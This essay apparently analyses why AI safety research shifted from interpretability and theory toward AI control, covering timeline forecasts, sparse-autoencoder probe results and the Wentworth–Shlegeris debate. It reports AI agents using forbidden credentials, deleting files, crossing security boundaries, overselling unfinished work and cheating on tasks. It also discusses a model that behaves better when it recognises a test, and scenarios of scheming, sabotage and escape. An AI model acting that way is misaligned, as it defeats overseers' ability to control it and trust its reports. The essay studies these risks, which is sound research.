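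About a year later, in December 2023, Redwood researchers published their first paper on control, *AI Control* (Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2023). In January 2024, Redwood argued in a post on the case for control that evaluating control requires only evaluating capabilities. This is a reason to see control as a better opportunity, but it explains why Redwood started working on control better than why it stopped working on interpretability, so the reason for this change is less certain than the others.

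Wentworth saw the same new models and forecasts but kept working on natural abstractions. By the end of 2024 he was arguing that much of the field chose problems because they were easy to make progress on, which he called "streetlighting". His case shows that short timelines did not force researchers to abandon abstraction, though staying may have been easier for him because he had only a few collaborators and no large organisation to redirect.

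### Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind had a more specific reason to change course, because its main method, sparse autoencoders, did badly in a test. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a very large dictionary. Researchers hope that each item, called a latent, corresponds to one concept the model uses. If this worked well, they could identify the model's ontology directly by looking through the dictionary, without first supplying their own concepts.

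Nobody had a list of the model's true concepts to compare the dictionary with, so in March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a test on a practical task. They tried to use the internal activity of Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small language model, to detect harmful intent in users' requests. They used 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 for validation. Another 3,850 came from different datasets and included new ways of disguising a request. Some of these requests only looked harmful, and others were harmful but did not look it.

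The team compared two kinds of detector, both trained on labelled examples. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns how much weight to give each number in the model's internal state. A sparse probe can use only a few of the autoencoder's latents. The researchers expected the sparse probe to do better on unfamiliar requests because, with so few latents, it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

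The sparse probes did worse than the linear probe, which was almost perfect even on unfamiliar requests. A sparse probe with a single latent could not fit even the training examples. One with about 20 latents fit them and did well on new requests of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe.

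The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity to test whether the autoencoder lost information. The table gives the linear probe's original score and how much performance dropped with each of two autoencoders. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 1.0 is perfect.

| Requests | Linear probe on the model's activity (AUROC) | Loss with the original autoencoder | Loss with the autoencoder trained further on chat data |
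|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 1.0 | 0.00087 | 0.0013 |
| New requests of the same kind | 1.0 | 0.0018 | 0.0024 |
| Unfamiliar requests | 0.999 | 0.048 | 0.039 |

The loss with the original autoencoder was about 27 times as large on unfamiliar requests as on new requests of a familiar kind. A test on familiar data alone would have missed most of the problem. This is a milder version of the problem in ELK, where the two reporters perform equally well on the training data.

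Smith and colleagues couldn't tell from this result whether the model lacks a concept of harmful intent, in which case the linear probe succeeded by combining many other concepts, or has one that the autoencoder failed to learn. They were also unsure whether models have a set of "true concepts" at all. The linear probe's success doesn't solve ELK either, because the probe learned from human labels.

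The comparison also slightly favoured the linear probe, because the team had used autoencoders to clean the data. One of the most useful latents responded to question marks, and only the harmless examples contained questions. Without this discovery, the linear probe might have learned to detect question marks too. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods without autoencoders were about as good at finding such accidental patterns. Two members of the DeepMind team also co-wrote that paper, so the two sets of results are not fully independent.

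Smith and colleagues called their results "disheartening" but said these alone would not have made them change direction. They were also influenced by negative results from several other projects, including attempts to use autoencoders to steer models or make them forget information. They decided to give fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority and suspected that the field had invested too much in it.

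### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

A broader change came in December 2025, when Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. Researchers would instead choose a problem that matters for making AGI safe, then find a "proxy task", which they can measure on current models and which should track progress on that problem. Curiosity-driven research would continue, but researchers would aim to look for a proxy task after about two weeks and move on if they couldn't find one.

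The team's main reasons at the time were that progress towards complete reverse-engineering had been disappointing and that more capable models had made new questions testable. Its leading example came from Anthropic's tests of the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which found misaligned behaviour in 0% of cases because the model often recognized that it was being tested. Researchers compared the model's internal activity on just two prompts, one about a test and one about real use, and subtracted the difference while the model ran. The measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. The method was simple and left most of the model unexplained, and the problem had only recently become serious enough to study.

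Timelines were also part of Google DeepMind's argument. The team wanted its work to pay off within about ten years, and it gave enough weight to the possibility of AGI in 2 to 5 years to prefer work that would be useful by then. But it also wrote that "tighter feedback loops still matter" even if AGI is 20 years away, because it thought research with regular feedback makes faster progress. It considered either argument enough to support much of the new approach. If the team understood its own reasons correctly, it would have felt less urgency under a longer forecast but would not have returned to reverse-engineering.

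The team's harshest criticism of its earlier work was of its 2024 effort to get autoencoders to reconstruct a model's activity more accurately with fewer latents. In retrospect, it called this a significant tactical error, because nobody knew what a better score meant for how useful the method was. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said much the same in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), adding that he had not learned much in the first half of 2024. The March 2025 report supports part of this account, since it already described the lack of a ground truth to compare with as a problem. But it came a year later, so it doesn't show that the mistake was obvious in 2024.

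Neither document treats autoencoders as useless. Nanda considered them good at suggesting explanations researchers had not thought of, but poor at detecting or changing a concept researchers already had in mind. But Wiblin, introducing an interview, reported Nanda's view that the most ambitious version of this research is probably dead.

Arb Research now lists pragmatic interpretability as a separate agenda that aims, among other things, to develop monitoring and control tools quickly. The largest change in interpretability among these cases therefore brought the field closer to control research without requiring anyone to join a control team.

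### How forecasts moved

Timelines in the best-known surveys of AI researchers shortened abruptly between 2022 and 2023. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, while a similar survey a year earlier had put the date 13 years later.

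Forecast dates on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events, had begun to fall earlier. In the spring of 2022, the median date for "weakly general AI", a single system that passes a fixed list of tests, fell by more than a decade, to the late 2020s. The median for a more demanding question, about the first general AI system, fell from around 2040 at the end of 2022 to the early 2030s by the middle of 2023.

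Forecasts were less uniform in 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its median forecasts earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). The Metaculus median for weakly general AI, however, moved later between August 2025 and July 2026. In June, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reported a much later date, with the median expert on its panel expecting AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100.

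| Date of forecast | Forecasters | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AI researchers | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2060 |
| Autumn 2023 | AI researchers | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
| Autumn 2023 | MIRI's researchers | AGI, on a definition from Metaculus | about 2032 |
| Spring 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
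| July 2026 | Metaculus users | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus users | First general AI system | October 2032 |

These forecasts don't form a single series because they are for different events. The Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 is for AI that is better than a highly skilled professional in every occupation that is not mainly physical. That date can't be compared directly with a date for passing a short list of tests, and it isn't evidence that forecasts moved later after the survey that gave 2047.

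The median can also move later without people expecting a longer wait, because forecasts for an event that hasn't happened tend to move later as time passes. Between August 2025 and July 2026, the expected wait for weakly general AI grew only if the median moved later by more than about 11 months. The median for the first general AI system was in the early 2030s in 2023 and still is, so the expected wait is now about three years shorter.

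### Which came first

The next table sets the changes in research beside the forecasts of the same period.

| Date | Change in research | Forecasts | Main reason given at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | MIRI says its 2017 research effort largely failed | Before the falls of 2022 and 2023 | Lack of progress |
| During 2022 | ARC develops heuristic explanations | Metaculus medians falling | A more promising route to ELK |
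| During 2023 | MIRI puts policy first | Falling in surveys and on Metaculus | Too little progress for the time left; a better opportunity in policy |
| December 2023 | Redwood publishes on control | After the main falls | A better opportunity |
| March 2025 | Google DeepMind gives autoencoders a lower priority | Already short on Metaculus | Failed tests |
| December 2025 | Google DeepMind turns to pragmatic interpretability | Weakly general AI moving later on Metaculus | Disappointing progress and more capable models, with short timelines as one premise |
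| Summer 2026 | Christiano returns to ARC | Shorter for AI Futures, later for weakly general AI on Metaculus | Existing methods may break down |

The order of events is only weak evidence that falling forecasts caused research programmes to change. Forecasts fell in 2022 and 2023, before MIRI turned to policy, Redwood published on control and Google DeepMind made its two changes, but any later change would fit that order, whatever its cause. The earliest event in the table is more informative, because MIRI had lost hope in its main research effort more than a year before the Metaculus medians fell in 2022, so their fall can't explain that loss.

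MIRI acted on its own staff's forecast when it decided to change its priorities. In the autumn of 2023, its researchers' median forecast was about 2032, while the survey of thousands of other researchers conducted at about the same time gave 2047. The survey's results came out in January 2024, after MIRI had made its decision.

Researchers did not clearly return to theory when forecasts moved later. The only sustained move to later dates was on Metaculus's question about weakly general AI, and Google DeepMind's team moved further from its theoretical ambitions during those months. Christiano returned to ARC near the end of the same period, but he did not argue that there was now more time. He expected any delay to last months or years and wanted to prepare for it. He used short timelines as part of his case for theory when he announced his return, although MIRI used them in its own announcement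 as part of the case against it.

Forecasts and research priorities could also have changed together without one causing the other. GPT-4 and its successors made powerful AI seem closer. They also gave researchers models whose misbehaviour was worth testing, and made politicians more willing to listen to MIRI. A researcher with no opinion about when AGI will arrive might still have moved to experiments because there was more to experiment on. Google DeepMind gave this reason explicitly in its statements.

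MIRI, ARC and Google DeepMind all gave reasons other than short timelines for their decisions at the time, so timelines were not the only cause. Five cases are too few to estimate how much timelines contributed across the field. They also aren't a random sample, and organisations that publish long explanations of their decisions may differ from those that don't. Much of the growth in control research came from teams at AI companies and a government institute, whose members may never have worked on abstraction. The histories of older programmes can't explain why those people chose control when they entered the field.

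A better test would be a programme that lengthened its own forecast and then had to decide whether to return to theory. None of the five has reported doing so.

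## Arguments that short timelines justify the shift, and the replies

A forecast can justify a change in research even if the people who made the change had other reasons. The usual argument is that research can't make a dangerous AI system safer if it is unfinished when the system is in use, so researchers who expect little time should prefer work they can finish. But this doesn't necessarily favour control over ontology identification, because a working theory of how an AI system's concepts match human ones might be worth much more than a good set of safeguards, and AI systems might complete it if people ran out of time.

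### The deadline argument as a formula

The value of a line of research is a sum over possible deadlines:

V = Σ p(T) × q(T) × B(T)

T is a deadline, p(T) is its probability, q(T) is the chance that the research has produced a usable result by then, and B(T) is the benefit of having that result. Short timelines make early deadlines more likely. This hardly changes the value of a safeguard that developers could use next month, but it sharply lowers the value of research for which q(T) stays near zero for ten years.

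The following numbers are invented to illustrate the formula. Suppose the deadline is either short or long. Control work has a 0.8 chance of a benefit of 1 in both cases, so its expected benefit is 0.8. Ontology work has a 0.3 chance of a benefit of 5 if the deadline is long, and no benefit if it is short. If s is the chance of a short deadline, the expected benefit of ontology work is 0.3 × 5 × (1 − s), or 1.5 × (1 − s). Control work therefore has the higher expected benefit when s is above about 47%.

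| Chance of a short deadline | Value of control work | Value of ontology work |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.8 | 1.05 |
| 47% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 70% | 0.8 | 0.45 |

The threshold is sensitive to the other numbers. If a successful theory were worth 10 instead of 5, control would be the better choice only when the probability of a short deadline exceeded 73%. If the theory had a 0.1 chance of success instead of 0.3, control would be the better choice even if the deadline were certain to be long. So two people who agree about timelines can still disagree about which work to do because they estimate the other numbers differently.

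Google DeepMind's researchers make a similar argument in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They are highly uncertain about timelines but find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030. They therefore want an "anytime" approach, one that developers could implement quickly if necessary. Such an approach has a high q(T) at every deadline. For the same reason, they concentrate on measures that fit easily into how companies already train models.

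In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, imagined a company that expects to build AGI by 2027 and will accept a delay of at most three months. He assumed that researchers would make no major breakthroughs and would have to rely on better versions of existing tools, including control. At minimum, his plan required the company to protect its models from theft and to ensure that the first AI system that greatly speeds up alignment research is not scheming successfully. That system might then do a hundred years' worth of human safety research in less than a year.

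Assuming no breakthroughs amounts to setting q(T) to zero for ontology work when the deadline is short. This is prudent in an emergency plan, which shouldn't depend on a discovery nobody has made. But it's a poor basis for dividing a whole field's effort, because it assumes the answer for one scenario and leaves out the others. Hobbhahn's dates were his own median forecast, but he asked people with longer timelines only to treat those dates as plausible, for example more than 10% likely. A 10% chance is enough reason to have a plan, but in the example above it would still leave ontology work well ahead.

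### Which deadline, and how much is at stake

Benefits may also differ between short and long timelines. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research group Forethought, compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: 2027, 2035 and 2045. It estimates that if people avoid an AI takeover, the future is worth 30–50% more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one, mainly because a very early date makes extreme concentration of power more likely. Preventing a takeover is therefore worth more on the 2035 timeline. Multiplying all the long-deadline benefits in the example by 1.3 to 1.5 raises the threshold from 47% to between 53% and 57%.

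This adjustment helps ontology work only if that work produces useful results by about 2035. Forethought estimated that the future would be worth less on the 2045 timeline than on either of the others, chiefly because authoritarian governments would have more influence over it. The researchers called their note rough and were not confident in its methods, so the size of the adjustment is very uncertain. They also thought people who can already do useful work should probably focus on short timelines, and funders should focus on medium ones, because it is hard to train researchers or spend large sums well in two years.

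The two kinds of research may also have different deadlines. Control has to be ready for early transformative AI, the first systems able to speed up research greatly. Much ontology research is meant for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, which may come later. David Manheim argued in a comment on a post about long-term research that superintelligence could be a long way off even if a weaker form of AGI arrives soon. Suppose there is a 70% chance of early transformative AI within a few years, but only half of those cases lead quickly to superintelligence. The chance of a short deadline for ontology work is then 35%, and in the example its value is 0.98, compared with 0.8 for control. AGI forecasts are therefore the wrong basis for valuing research that would still be useful some years after AGI arrives.

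### Handing over unfinished research

Manheim was commenting on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, in which Vladimir Nesov (2025) argued that AI systems could complete research that people had only begun. Automated researchers will need direction, which a partly developed agenda can give them. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI systems' own judgement about what to study. Nesov thought this made it reasonable to work even on subjects that people alone could not bring to practical use for decades. He had in mind agent foundations and decision theory, since control and language model interpretability are more likely to be useful soon anyway.

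In the example, if a short deadline has a probability of 70%, ontology work is worth 0.45, which is 0.35 less than control. Suppose automated researchers have a probability r of finishing the remaining work by a short deadline, and the completed theory still has a 0.3 chance of success. This adds 0.7 × r × 1.5 to the value of ontology work, where 1.5 is the expected value of a completed theory. Ontology work then matches control when r is one-third, which gives only a 10% chance of a usable theory by a short deadline.

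This calculation credits today's researchers with everything the AI systems achieve. If automated researchers starting from nothing would have a 20% chance of finishing in time, today's work should be credited only with the increase above 20%. Automated researchers would then need a 53% chance with the head start from today's work for ontology work to match the alternative.

One commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, thought that short timelines probably make long-term research ten times less useful. In the example, r would then be 0.1, well below the one-third needed. He also worried that a mistaken agenda could lead automated researchers in the wrong direction, and that theorists had an obvious motive to believe Nesov's argument. That motive is real but isn't evidence about r, and people who work on control have a similar motive to believe in short deadlines.

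Another commenter, Nikola Jurkovic, asked who would tell the AI systems to do this research. Jurkovic argued that a company's automated workforce is unlikely to pursue an agenda the company's leaders don't respect, so theorists should make their work credible to people outside their own circle. Wentworth disagreed. He argued that no company stays far ahead of the others for long, and that as long as one of them sells access to a model near the frontier, outside researchers can use it for whatever they like. Other commenters replied that companies might keep most of their computing power for their own research, or stop selling their most capable models because customers could do harm with them. If so, r depends partly on business decisions unrelated to the quality of the theory.

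The prospect of automated researchers also affects which human work is urgent. *You should delay engineering heavy research* argues that if AI is about to make engineering much easier, people should put off large technical projects unless the timing matters. It compares some of these projects to a space probe that a faster one, launched years later, will overtake. This argument favours working out concepts now over building big experiments to test them, but it gives little reason to delay control work, since safeguards have to be ready when the systems that need them arrive. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith expected conceptual research to be harder to automate than experiments because people find it harder to evaluate. But he also thought that automated experimental researchers could help greatly in automating the rest.

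### Wentworth's case against control research

Wentworth's main objection to control, in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), was that it addresses too small a part of the danger. He took control research to be concerned only with scheming in early transformative AI. He thought most of the risk of human extinction came from superintelligence, and that early systems would contribute to that risk mainly by failing to solve the problem of aligning their successors. This objection does not depend on any particular forecast or on his charge of streetlighting.

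In the outcome Wentworth considered typical, a company builds an AI system that can greatly speed up research, and its alignment team asks the system how to align a superintelligence. The system produces what he calls slop, work that looks good on a first reading but is wrong. The team can't test the proposal on a real superintelligence without risking disaster, and it has little experience of the problem because it has only worked on weaker systems. The team concludes that it has a solution, the company builds the superintelligence, and nobody discovers the mistake in time.

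No AI system in this story deceives anyone on purpose. In one variant, the team uses interpretability tools to check whether the system is scheming and correctly finds that it is not, but that doesn't make the system's research right. In another, the system is sycophantic and finds clever arguments for ideas the team already likes. Wentworth accepted that estimates of 2–20% for successful scheming by early systems were sensible, but he thought most of the danger lay elsewhere. Adding more generations of AI between the early systems and superintelligence does not remove the difficulty, because each generation has to solve the alignment problems of the next.

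A commenter objected that once AI systems had solved famous problems in physics or biology, we would know they could produce more than slop. Wentworth expected the same systems to solve such problems and still produce slop. People can check a prediction in physics, but they judge alignment research partly by whether it convinces them. Training therefore rewards arguments that suit the evaluators' biases, and these can score higher than correct ones. Similarly, he argued that on a question most experts get wrong, a model trained on their approval may give their answer even if, in some sense, it internally represents the right one.

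That model is the human simulator from ELK, with alignment researchers in place of the people watching the vault. A solution to ELK would help because researchers could ask the model whether it represents its own argument as sound. It would help less in another case Wentworth described, in which a language model writes mediocre research because it is imitating mediocre researchers, without modeling what a better one would write. That model may have no knowledge of the flaw to elicit. So his argument supports some ontology research, but it doesn't show that such research would prevent most slop.

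In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute developed this worry into a more careful argument. They considered a programme in which each generation of AI systems helps to judge whether the next is safe, and identified three ways it could fail. The systems could sabotage the research, they and their human colleagues could fail to find a solution and recognise that they had failed, or they could produce a convincing assessment with errors that nobody notices. Control mainly addresses sabotage, but Bowkis and colleagues argued that undetected errors could be catastrophic even without it.

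Their reason is that alignment research contains many tasks with no clear standard of success, on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a test on a weaker model implies about a stronger one, or combining pieces of evidence that share assumptions. Suppose each of five experiments has a 10% chance of misleading us. All five will mislead us once in 100,000 times if their errors are independent, but it could happen once in ten if they all depend on the same doubtful assumption. AI systems may make this worse because they share training data and methods, and because training on human approval leaves mainly the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch.

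The argument counts against Nesov's proposal as well as against control. If automated researchers produce slop wherever people can't check the work, they may produce it when they take over an unfinished theory of abstraction. Mathematics is a partial exception, and Bowkis and colleagues count proving a theorem among the tasks with clear standards. But a proof can't show that the theorem's definitions capture what people mean by a concept, so someone still has to judge that. The one-third chance in the example should therefore be the chance that automated researchers complete a sound theory, which is lower than the chance that they complete one that looks sound.

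There is also reason to hope that slop can be avoided. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* argues that AI systems that learn to seek the truth on tasks people can check may keep doing so on much harder ones, provided that they don't start out badly misaligned and can stay aligned. That condition matters because making sure that the first systems aren't working against their developers is close to what control researchers are trying to do. *Agenda Reflection: Testing Automated Alignment* (2026) asks a question that follows from Wentworth's argument, which is how developers would know whether a model they have under control can really help with alignment.

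### Shlegeris's reply and the open disagreement

Buck Shlegeris, one of the Redwood researchers who began the work on control, called Wentworth's post a reasonable account of control's main limitations. But he did not think it showed that control should receive less than, say, 20% of all safety research effort. He thought that an early system that escaped, or that sabotaged research on a large scale, would be very bad in almost any future. Preventing this seemed robustly good to him, and he thought sceptics had some burden to show that it could be ignored. He hadn't justified control's importance with a detailed estimate, partly because this would require forecasting how powerful AI would be developed.

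Shlegeris also said that control was broader than Wentworth had described, because it includes getting useful research from a scheming system. Redwood had mostly studied how to prevent sudden catastrophes, since that problem was technically simpler. Shlegeris thought control would probably still reduce risk from moderately superhuman systems. But he did not count getting good research from a system that isn't scheming as a control problem, so most of what Wentworth called slop fell outside control as both of them described it.

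Shlegeris's figure of 20% for control leaves 80% of the effort for everything else, so it is less of a threat to ontology research than it may seem. Control accounted for only about 3% of the outputs listed in the 2025 review of the field. Its share of effort would have to be about seven times its share of those outputs to have reached 20%. In his reply, Shlegeris defends the growth of control but not a decline in theory, so one can accept everything he said and still think that ontology research should grow.

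About eight months later, Wentworth returned to the discussion because he thought readers had mistaken his silence for a failure to answer. He thought Shlegeris had not argued against the core of the critique, and that he himself had not argued strongly against Shlegeris's central belief. Shlegeris expected scheming in early transformative AI to be likely and hard to fix compared with other problems, while Wentworth expected it to be either unlikely or relatively easy to deal with. They hadn't debated this in depth, and Wentworth was content to leave it there.

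In the comments, Wentworth listed several possibilities that together seemed to him more probable than the standard scheming story. For example, reading a model's written reasoning might still be enough to catch it scheming, or schemers might fail because they didn't cooperate with one another. Shlegeris pointed out that slop would be much harder to deal with if the AI systems were also scheming. Wentworth agreed that he was relying on scheming being too rare or too incompetent to be the main obstacle. He argued that if today's levels of slop and scheming continued, slop would be by far the greater barrier to using AI systems for alignment. That is a claim about which problem will grow faster, and experiments on current models can only partly test it.

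Other defenders of control questioned the goal that Wentworth attributed to it. They hoped that early systems, instead of aligning a superintelligence directly, would help build successors at least as trustworthy as human researchers, and that those successors would take over safety research. One defender considered building such successors a notably easier task. This plan lowers the standard the first systems have to meet, but it also requires people to decide when a successor deserves their trust, which is one of the judgements that Bowkis and colleagues expect to go wrong.

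Short timelines weaken this defence in one respect. A commenter argued that if superintelligence follows within a few years of early transformative AI, people are unlikely to have suitable alignment methods by then, so the early systems would have to invent new research agendas, not merely assist with existing ones. The shorter this gap, the more control's value depends on AI systems doing open-ended research that is hard to check. A longer gap would let people do more of that research themselves, including work on ontology identification.

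Critics also feared that companies would use controlled systems to speed up superintelligence development as much as alignment research, leaving the gap between the two as wide as before. Shlegeris replied that this objection applies to almost anything that gives developers more options, and that control was never meant to be a complete plan.

### A model with two phases

Another commenter put numbers on Wentworth's argument. Humanity has to survive early transformative AI (phase one) and then superintelligence (phase two). The commenter assumed a 10% risk of disaster in phase one and a 99% risk in phase two, so the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.01, or 9 in 1,000. Spending a billion dollars on control would cut the phase-one risk to 5% and raise survival to 9.5 in 1,000, while spending it on alignment would cut the phase-two risk to 98% and raise survival to 18 in 1,000.

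The commenter offered this as a reply to Wentworth, reasoning that both investments look worthwhile when the whole future is at stake. That follows if there is money for both. But on these numbers, alignment spending gains 18 times as much as control spending (9 in 1,000 against 0.5 in 1,000), so someone with only one billion dollars should follow Wentworth and spend it on alignment.

The ranking reverses when phase one is riskier than phase two. The commenter assumed that each billion roughly doubles the odds of survival in its phase. Doubling the odds raises a survival probability of x to 2x / (1 + x), which multiplies it by 2 / (1 + x). This multiplier is close to 2 when survival is unlikely and close to 1 when it is almost certain, so equally effective spending does more good in the riskier phase.

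The table shows survival per 1,000 for several combinations. Its values come from doubling the odds exactly, so the first row differs slightly from the commenter's rounded figures. The last column shows how likely alignment research must be to meet the deadline for its expected gain to match that of control, assuming control is certain to be ready and late alignment research is worth nothing.

| Risk in phase one | Risk in phase two | No extra spending | Control spending | Alignment spending | Chance of arriving in time that alignment needs |
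|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 9.0 | 9.47 | 17.8 | 5% |
| 10% | 50% | 450 | 474 | 600 | 16% |
| 10% | 25% | 675 | 711 | 771 | 37% |
| 10% | 10% | 810 | 853 | 853 | 100% |
| 10% | 5% | 855 | 900 | 877 | Control wins regardless |
| 50% | 99% | 5.0 | 6.67 | 9.9 | 34% |
| 50% | 25% | 375 | 500 | 429 | Control wins regardless |

People who are nearly certain that superintelligence would be disastrous therefore have the least reason to choose control because of a short deadline. With the commenter's risks, a 5% chance that alignment research arrives in time is enough to favor it over control. Someone who puts the risk in phase two at 25% needs a 37% chance, so shorter timelines could easily change which option they favor. MIRI's turn to policy is consistent with this, because MIRI thought theory was very unlikely to arrive in time.

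The model treats the phases as separate, which leaves out a benefit of control that Shlegeris considered important. If early systems sabotage alignment research in phase one, the effects appear in phase two, so control that prevented the sabotage would reduce the risk in both phases. But on the commenter's numbers, control spending would match alignment spending only if it also cut the risk in phase two from 99% to about 98.1%, nearly as much as alignment spending does. Someone might believe this if they expect AI systems to do almost all the important research and many of those systems to be scheming, but it is much harder to believe on Wentworth's view of scheming.

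A second weakness is the assumption that both fields are about equally neglected and tractable. Nobody has shown that a billion dollars would double the odds of surviving superintelligence, or that researchers could spend that much usefully on theory. The model also counts all work on stronger systems as "alignment", and ontology identification is only one kind. The model gives a good reason not to judge control only by phase one, or theory only by its deadline, but it can't be used to decide how much of the alignment money should go to ontology identification.

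### What the incidents of 2026 add

In some incidents in 2026, AI agents acted outside the scope their developers had authorized. These incidents make the case for near-term safeguards less dependent on forecasts, because agents already in use need safeguards now. Restricting what an agent can access and monitoring what it does can limit the damage, whatever caused the behaviour.

The cause of misbehaviour matters more for the argument about scheming. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt wrote that AI systems sometimes used credentials they shouldn't have, deleted files or crossed security boundaries on difficult tasks. He had seen this only occasionally in his own work, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, but others had reported it too. Much more often, the systems oversold unfinished work or cheated on a task without making this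 clear. He did not think the behaviour reflected coherent misaligned goals or intentional sabotage. He suspected that training had rewarded the appearance of success on tasks that are hard to grade.

Such behaviour therefore supports spending on safeguards more than the belief that early systems will scheme. Wentworth's narrow definition of control would exclude most of this behaviour, although many of the same measures would apply to it. However, Greenblatt thought the training faults he suspected could also produce schemers later, so the evidence has some relevance to Shlegeris's side of the disagreement.

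Incidents of this type provide very little evidence about slop. Someone can find the use of a forbidden credential in a log, but an agent that writes a mistaken argument about alignment while staying within its permissions breaks no rule and may leave nothing for a monitor to notice. Publicized incidents will therefore tend to overrepresent the failures that control can address, and a field that sets its priorities by them would underestimate the failures that Wentworth worries about.

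Greenblatt, who worked at the organisation that started control research, was by then forecasting much the same danger that Wentworth described. He gave about a 70% chance that the problems he saw would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his, since companies have commercial reasons to fix them. But he thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on tasks so hard to check that experts often disagree about the answers. He also expected people to hand nearly all safety research to AI systems once they were capable enough, and the systems would then need to do such tasks well.

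Reports that an agent exceeded its authority also don't show how the agent represented that authority. It may have understood the limit much as its developers did and exceeded it anyway, or its concept of what it was allowed to do may have differed from theirs in unusual cases. Greenblatt found that when he asked a model whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically admitted right away that it had not, which suggests that some of these systems have the relevant information and fail to act on it. A safeguard that blocks the action works in either case, but retraining may not, because an agent that ignores a limit needs different correction from one that misunderstands it. Telling the two apart is a problem of ontology identification.

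## Whether the field selects for quick visible results

Arguments about the value of research affect a field only through the people who stay in it, and researchers need a grant or a job to stay. If funders and employers mostly reward results they can see within a year or so, control research could outgrow ontology identification even if nobody had a good reason to prefer control.

### Wentworth's selection model

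*The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) describes two imaginary newcomers, Alice and Bob, who have just finished computer science degrees and each get a short grant or a place on a training programme. Alice spends a few months on ELK. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she can't make progress on it, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, a proposed method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. He produces small but tangible results and feels that he is making progress, so he continues and his funders keep paying him.

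Neither Alice nor Bob is careless. Alice is right that she lacks traction, and if she had stayed, she might have burned out, or her funders might have correctly noticed that she had produced nothing. But although Bob's progress is easy to measure, it is very hard to measure whether his work makes humanity safer. If this happens across a field, most of the people left will be working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter.

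Wentworth conceded in an aside that the easy problems might be the right ones to work on. He also assumed that most alignment researchers were streetlighting, and referred readers who disagreed to earlier essays. His model therefore explains how a field could neglect hard problems, but it doesn't show that alignment research has done so.

He described a special case in which the head of an AI company wants to win the race to AGI and needs a safety strategy. One adviser thinks alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. Another has views that, read generously, sometimes permit it. The company adopts the second adviser's views and makes them even friendlier to racing. Here the company selects for beliefs instead of results. This selection could have helped control research, since control lets companies use models they don't fully trust. But a company that sincerely considered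 control the best protection available would hire the same people.

### An example with grant renewals

Suppose two research agendas are equally valuable and each starts with 100 people. During each grant, a researcher has a 0.8 chance of producing a visible result on the quick agenda and a 0.3 chance on the slow one. The funder renews a grant only if the researcher produces a visible result. These numbers are invented.

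| Rounds of renewal | Left in the quick agenda | Left in the slow agenda | Slow agenda's share of those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 80 | 30 | 27% |
| 2 | 64 | 9 | 12% |
| 3 | 51 | 2.7 | 5% |
| 4 | 41 | 0.8 | 2% |

After four rounds, 41% of the people who started in the quick agenda remain, compared with 0.8% in the slow one. Every number in the table would be the same if the quick agenda were ten times as valuable as the slow one or a tenth as valuable, because the calculation doesn't include the value of either agenda. We would therefore see many people in control and few in theory whether selection had ruined the field's priorities or those priorities were right.

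Newcomers reduce the effect. If 100 people join each agenda every round, the quick agenda settles at 500 people (100/0.2) and the slow one at about 143 (100/0.7). The slow agenda survives, but 70% of its members are on their first grant, compared with 20% in the quick one. Having so few experienced members could do a lot of harm in a subject that takes years to learn, and the problem wouldn't show up in a steady headcount.

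The theoretical agendas in alignment don't fit this pattern. Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy were leading theirs in 2022 and still were in 2025, so these groups have kept their most experienced people. Perhaps established theorists find funders who don't insist on quick results. If so, the model may describe newcomers much better than established researchers.

A funder can remove much of the bias by making grants longer, without having to decide which agenda is better. Suppose it replaces four short grants with one that is four times as long, and still asks for at least one visible result. The chance of renewal is then 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, in the slow agenda and nearly 100% in the quick one. Under the four short grants, researchers in the slow agenda had a 0.8% chance of staying, for the same work over the same time. Longer grants wouldn't be enough for work that needs ten years to produce its first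 result.

### Tractability and other replies

In a later LessWrong review of Wentworth's post, one user argued that much of what Wentworth called streetlighting is researchers correctly prioritizing tractable problems, where an additional researcher can expect to make more progress. The reviewer agreed that streetlighting is sometimes a problem and that AI companies have incentives to believe alignment is easy.

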